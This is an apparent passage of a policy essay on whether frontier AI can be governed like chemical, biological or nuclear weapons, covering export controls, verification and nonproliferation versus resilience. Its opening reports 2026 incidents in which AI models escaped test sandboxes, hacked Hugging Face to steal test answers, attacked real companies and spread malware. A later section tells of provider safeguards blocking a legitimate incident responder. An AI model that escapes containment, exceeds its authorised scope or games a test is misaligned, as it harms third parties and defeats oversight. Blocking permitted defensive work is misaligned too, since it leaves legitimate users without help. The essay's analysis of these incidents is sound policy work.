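The incidents of July 2026 fit neither category well. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected it to the outside and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in and took them. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that they were trying to pass the test.

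The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, about one in 23,500, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open. The three models involved behaved differently:

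- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four of its runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
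- An unreleased research model broke into a company's system but stopped when it found evidence that the system was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and says the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the attacks. This is a fair account of a badly configured test, but it doesn't fully excuse Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising that its target was real. But the testers had instructed all of these models to hack something, so the incidents are not evidence that models commit crimes unprompted.

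More cases followed in August. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes an agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents based on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

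The risk rating for network attacks was already high, so counting accidents does not raise it. Accidents do change when the risk begins and whom a rule should bind. The Hugging Face attack involved a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. As long as only a few companies hold the models, accidental harm is easier to govern than misuse, because the regulator knows who is responsible and does not have to find an anonymous criminal. Released weights are harder to govern than their score suggests, since any of thousands of law-abiding users might run an agent that does damage.

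Detection is a weakness in both cases. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and the company found them in late July only because it went looking. The two victims it had contacted had noticed nothing. A duty to report incidents achieves little unless companies must also look for them.

### Dangers that nobody can list in advance

Sarin's toxicity doesn't change, so a control list that names it and its ingredients stays accurate. Pathogen lists worked in much the same way, although synthetic DNA had begun to undermine them.

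Nobody can compile such a list for a model's abilities without testing the model. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Alan Hickey, then at OpenAI, contrasts models with missiles, whose range and location an adversary can know. He notes that people can predict that the next model will be better overall, but not how much better in a particular field. Tests cover only the dangers somebody thought of, and the questions may have been in the model's training data. Further training on a small specialised dataset can cheaply change a model's abilities after testing, so an old test result may not describe the copy in use.

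Testing also creates some of the danger. To measure their models' full capabilities, OpenAI and Anthropic ran them without the safeguards used in their products, which is a large part of why the July incidents could happen. The mousepox experiment also created the danger it revealed. But a government could list smallpox without such an experiment, while a developer has to test a new model to rate it.

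These broken assumptions make frontier AI less governable than the scores suggest. This is especially true of released weights, because a developer can test the version it publishes but not the versions other people make from it. The provider of a hosted model can still test it after release and withdraw it if necessary.

Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by prohibiting purposes instead of listing items. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied attempts to limit weapons from the crossbow to cluster munitions. They conclude that early bans on new weapons are more likely to succeed if they are based on the weapon's intended use, as with the ban on lasers intended to blind people permanently, than on technical details that may change. For AI, however, somebody would still have to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

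### Governments that want the technology

By 2010, the governments Tucker hoped to advise had renounced chemical and biological weapons. They valued their chemical and drug industries, but they did not think their global standing depended on a lead in nerve agents.

Many governments do think this about AI. Hickey cites research that links a country's power to how well it spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through its economy. Electricity also gave navies faster ships with better communications. Scharre and Lamberth warn that armed forces see AI as "game-changing" and may refuse to rule out promising uses, even where the hype exceeds what they are buying.

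Rivalry makes export controls easier to adopt and rules on domestic companies harder. A government that wants to stay ahead has good reason to keep chips and weights from its competitors, and the United States has required licenses for chip exports despite the cost to its own industry. Such a government has much less reason to restrain its own companies, and the high diffusion score for training runs does not reflect this.

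Denying a technology to a rival can also backfire. Scharre and Lamberth point out that export controls may push the target to build its own industry, which leaves less to control later. Chinese chip makers' growing share of their home market is consistent with this, although China might well have backed them without export controls.

Rivals do sometimes agree to limit their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control treaties despite their hostility, and in 1922 the main naval powers limited their battleships largely to avoid the expense of a race. The cost of frontier training may eventually give Washington and Beijing a similar motive, though so far each seems more worried about falling behind than about the cost.

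### Use that a provider can supervise

A company that sells a chemical cannot see what the buyer does with it, so chemical controls focus on who may acquire which chemicals. A developer that releases a model's weights likewise cannot see what people do with them. But the provider of a hosted model can supervise each use as it happens, which makes hosted models more governable than their medium score for embodiment suggests.

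Supervision also blocks legitimate users. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company first tried to analyse its logs of the July attack with leading hosted models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) notes that one of the leading American companies had made the model that refused the requests.

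This is only one case, and providers can reduce the problem by checking who their customers are. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders. But this access helps most if an organisation has it before an attack, and a small hospital or town council is unlikely to have applied.

A provider may monitor its own use of a model less closely than its customers' use. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring its test logs in real time would have helped it find the July incidents sooner. Rules for hosted models should therefore cover the provider's own use as well as the public's.

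### A technology that also helps the defence

Sarin does not help anyone find sarin. Biology was already a partial exception, because techniques for rebuilding a virus also help researchers develop vaccines.

The overlap is much larger for AI. Hugging Face used AI to finish in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Hickey expects models to help arms inspectors too. Cheap satellites and sensors now collect more data than analysts can study. A model could combine images, radio signals and documents to find signs of a hidden site, and a country that wanted to cheat would have to fake all three consistently. But models also make convincing fakes cheaper to produce, and Hickey leaves the net effect open.

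In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, expects AI's effects on the spread of nuclear weapons to roughly cancel out. AI might help a country design centrifuge parts quickly, but it might also help inspectors identify the factories that make them.

The main consequence for Tucker's procedure is in the last step, where the assessor weighs costs and benefits. A restriction on nerve-agent ingredients barely affects gas-mask makers, whereas a restriction on models that are good at hacking takes a tool away from every security team. This favours giving vetted defenders access over banning a model outright. The EU's 36-person evaluation unit would also gain a lot from capable models, though it would probably have to get them from the companies it supervises.

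### Adjusting the scores

The table shows how each failed assumption makes governability differ from what the five scores suggest. It omits published methods because their low rating hardly changes.

| Assumption | Training run | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs a malicious user | Easier to govern | Easier | Harder |
| Experts can list the dangers | Little change | Harder | Much harder |
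| Governments want restraint | Harder to limit by treaty; easier to deny to rivals | Slightly harder | Harder |
| Possession is what matters | No change | Much easier | No change |
| The technology does not help the defence | Restrictions cost more | Restrictions cost more, unless defenders get access | Restrictions cost more |

Hosted models average 1.8 and released weights 1.4, a gap that two small scoring changes could close. The real difference is larger, mainly because providers can supervise how hosted models are used. The high rating for training runs better reflects what one government can require of its own companies than what two rival governments could agree on.

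### Can inspectors tell military AI from civilian AI?

Other researchers have proposed criteria, mostly for agreements between states. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify technologies by two properties that Tucker does not score. One is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. Vaynman and Volpe judge this by the technology's physical appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

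They applied this to 24 technologies. Some of their examples:

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range ballistic missiles | Nuclear technology |
| Many uses | Warships, aircraft | Cyber weapons, modern drones, space systems |

The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the NPT needed inspectors. Countries could accept them because nuclear plants are isolated from most other activities. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspections to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not mention any risk to their armed forces.

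In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they would reveal too much about other American systems, and the talks failed.

Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of many uses and poor distinguishability the "dead zone" for arms control, and put AI in it. They suggest that governments should agree on how to behave rather than on what they may possess. They admit that a government could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

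This seriously challenges the comparison between training runs and enrichment. A large data centre may hold confidential data from banks, hospitals and government departments, so letting in foreign inspectors could do a country far more harm than opening an enrichment plant to them. However, Vaynman and Volpe assess AI as a whole and ask whether its use is military. A limit on the size of every training run, whatever its purpose, would not require inspectors to answer that question. They might be able to check compliance by counting chips and measuring power use, without reading any code.

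Scharre and Lamberth point out that several Cold War treaties took this approach, limiting whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads, because the missile was easier to check than what it carried. But giving up a class of missile does not harm the civilian economy, while a limit on all large training runs would also sacrifice civilian benefits.

Hickey applies the same idea of distinguishability separately to each stage of a model's development and use. He rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for chips and high for the hardware of a weapon system. He therefore proposes, among other measures, limiting the weapons that a model may be connected to instead of limiting the model.

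Hickey's main precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Inspectors counted the missiles, checked serial numbers and watched them being destroyed. For AI, he suggests that countries test each other's models, along the lines of the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory.

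Hickey recognises two weaknesses in the INF comparison. Destroying a missile is permanent, but a country can change a weapon's software soon after inspectors leave. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed that intermediate-range missiles were destabilising, whereas in 2024 Hickey found no such consensus between the United States and China about foundation models. His proposals address dual use in the civil–military sense, so they would also do little about criminals who download a model.

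### Do governments want a limit, and could they keep it?

Scharre and Lamberth ask whether arms control is desirable to the governments concerned and whether it is feasible. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible or destabilising it seems. Feasibility depends on whether the agreement draws a clear line, whether armies can comply in practice, whether others can check that they do, and how many countries have to join. The number of countries is close to Tucker's diffusion criterion. His scheme has no equivalent of desirability, although military value explained much of the history of chemical and biological treaties.

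Their cases illustrate both parts. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but armies adopted the weapon anyway because it was so useful. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held, partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Restrictions on submarine warfare failed because crews could not follow the rules without losing the submarine's advantages.

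Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military AI is impractical. "No AI" is a much less clear rule than "no gas", and they doubt that countries can "bottle up" a technology with so many civilian uses. They think limits on particular uses are possible, and they describe four ways to verify them:

- inspecting software, which a country could change afterwards;
- limiting physical features that outsiders can see, such as a drone's size;
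- regulating observable behaviour, such as how uncrewed ships approach other vessels;
- controlling the chips, as long as few companies can make them.

By Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, a joint limit on frontier training runs would be fairly feasible, because it needs few countries to take part, can be set as a clear number and can be checked partly through chips. It would score poorly on desirability, since governments see great value in AI and have not yet experienced a catastrophe caused by it. In October 2022, Scharre and Lamberth were unsure how long companies would keep spending more on training. That spending has continued to grow, which strengthens the case for controlling chips.

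They also found that an agreement's legal status had little or no effect on its success. Countries broke binding treaties in both world wars, while members of the informal Australia Group have complied with its export controls. This complicates Tucker's procedure, which reserves hard law for the most governable technologies. That rule makes sense within a country, where courts can enforce the law. Between countries, a voluntary agreement that everyone can verify may be more useful than an unverifiable treaty.

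### Nonproliferation or resilience

If a dangerous ability will spread anyway, preparing for it may be better than trying to contain it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known argument for containment. They want governments to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments restrict fissile material and the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models. Beyond nonproliferation, their plan includes deterring rival states from trying to seize a decisive lead.

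The case for controls is strongest where attack is easier than defence. An engineered virus can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine, and power grids often run old software that their operators cannot quickly replace. Even an imperfect control is worth having where one successful attack could do enormous damage.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues the opposite in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She points out that the first model with a given ability is very expensive to build but later models reach the same level much more cheaply, so governments would have to control more and more people and computers to contain that ability. She recommends strengthening society's defences in the interval before an ability becomes widespread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer".

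In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also favour resilience. They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few organisations, whose failure could then harm everyone. They would place many defences outside the model. For instance, a request to a model for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the sender is running a fraud or a sales campaign, but the recipient's email provider can look for other signs of fraud.

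The two approaches overlap in practice. Supporters of either would welcome screening of DNA orders, and a plan to use an adaptation buffer works better if controls on weights lengthen the buffer. The two sides disagree mostly about three questions of fact.

How long controls remain effective depends on whether someone publishes the model's weights. If training a model takes 19,500 H200 chips running for 90 days, and better methods keep halving the required computation every eight months, the number of chips needed will fall to about 760, the threshold in the November export rule, in a little over three years. The plausible range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which gives a delay of about two to five and a half years. Chip controls could therefore delay a buyer who has to train the model from scratch by years. But open-weight models have lately trailed closed ones by only about four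 to eight months, and someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to train the model. Hendrycks and colleagues' case therefore depends heavily on persuading or forcing the leading open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, to withhold their best models.

**Does acquiring the technology give someone the ability to do harm?** Montgomery argues that it often doesn't. The centrifuge plans that A. Q. Khan took to Pakistan were incomplete and inaccurate, and came without the designers' tacit knowledge. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to develop its centrifuge, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler ones themselves. Khan's customers had the same difficulties, and the parts they ordered helped intelligence agencies track them. This is somewhat reassuring about biological weapons, which still require difficult laboratory work, but not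 very reassuring about hacking, because a downloaded model already works and requires no unusual parts that agencies could trace.

**How quickly can defenders adapt?** Hugging Face analysed the attack on it in hours, but hospitals and vaccine makers take much longer to adapt. Supporters of resilience therefore need to show that governments will pay to improve public services before the abilities spread, because the delay only helps if it is used to prepare.

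The July incidents complicate both positions. Nonproliferation is supposed to keep dangerous models with responsible companies, but the attacks came from models that two such companies held. The victims had no buffer because the research prototype had never been released, so outsiders could not have studied its capabilities.

How long an open-weight model takes to match GPT-6 Astra at hacking will test part of the dispute. Recent lags suggest this will happen by April 2027 at the latest. If it takes much longer, that would support the view that controls and the growing cost of training can hold back the most dangerous abilities. If such a model arrives sooner, the damage it causes will depend largely on how many organisations have repaired their systems by then.
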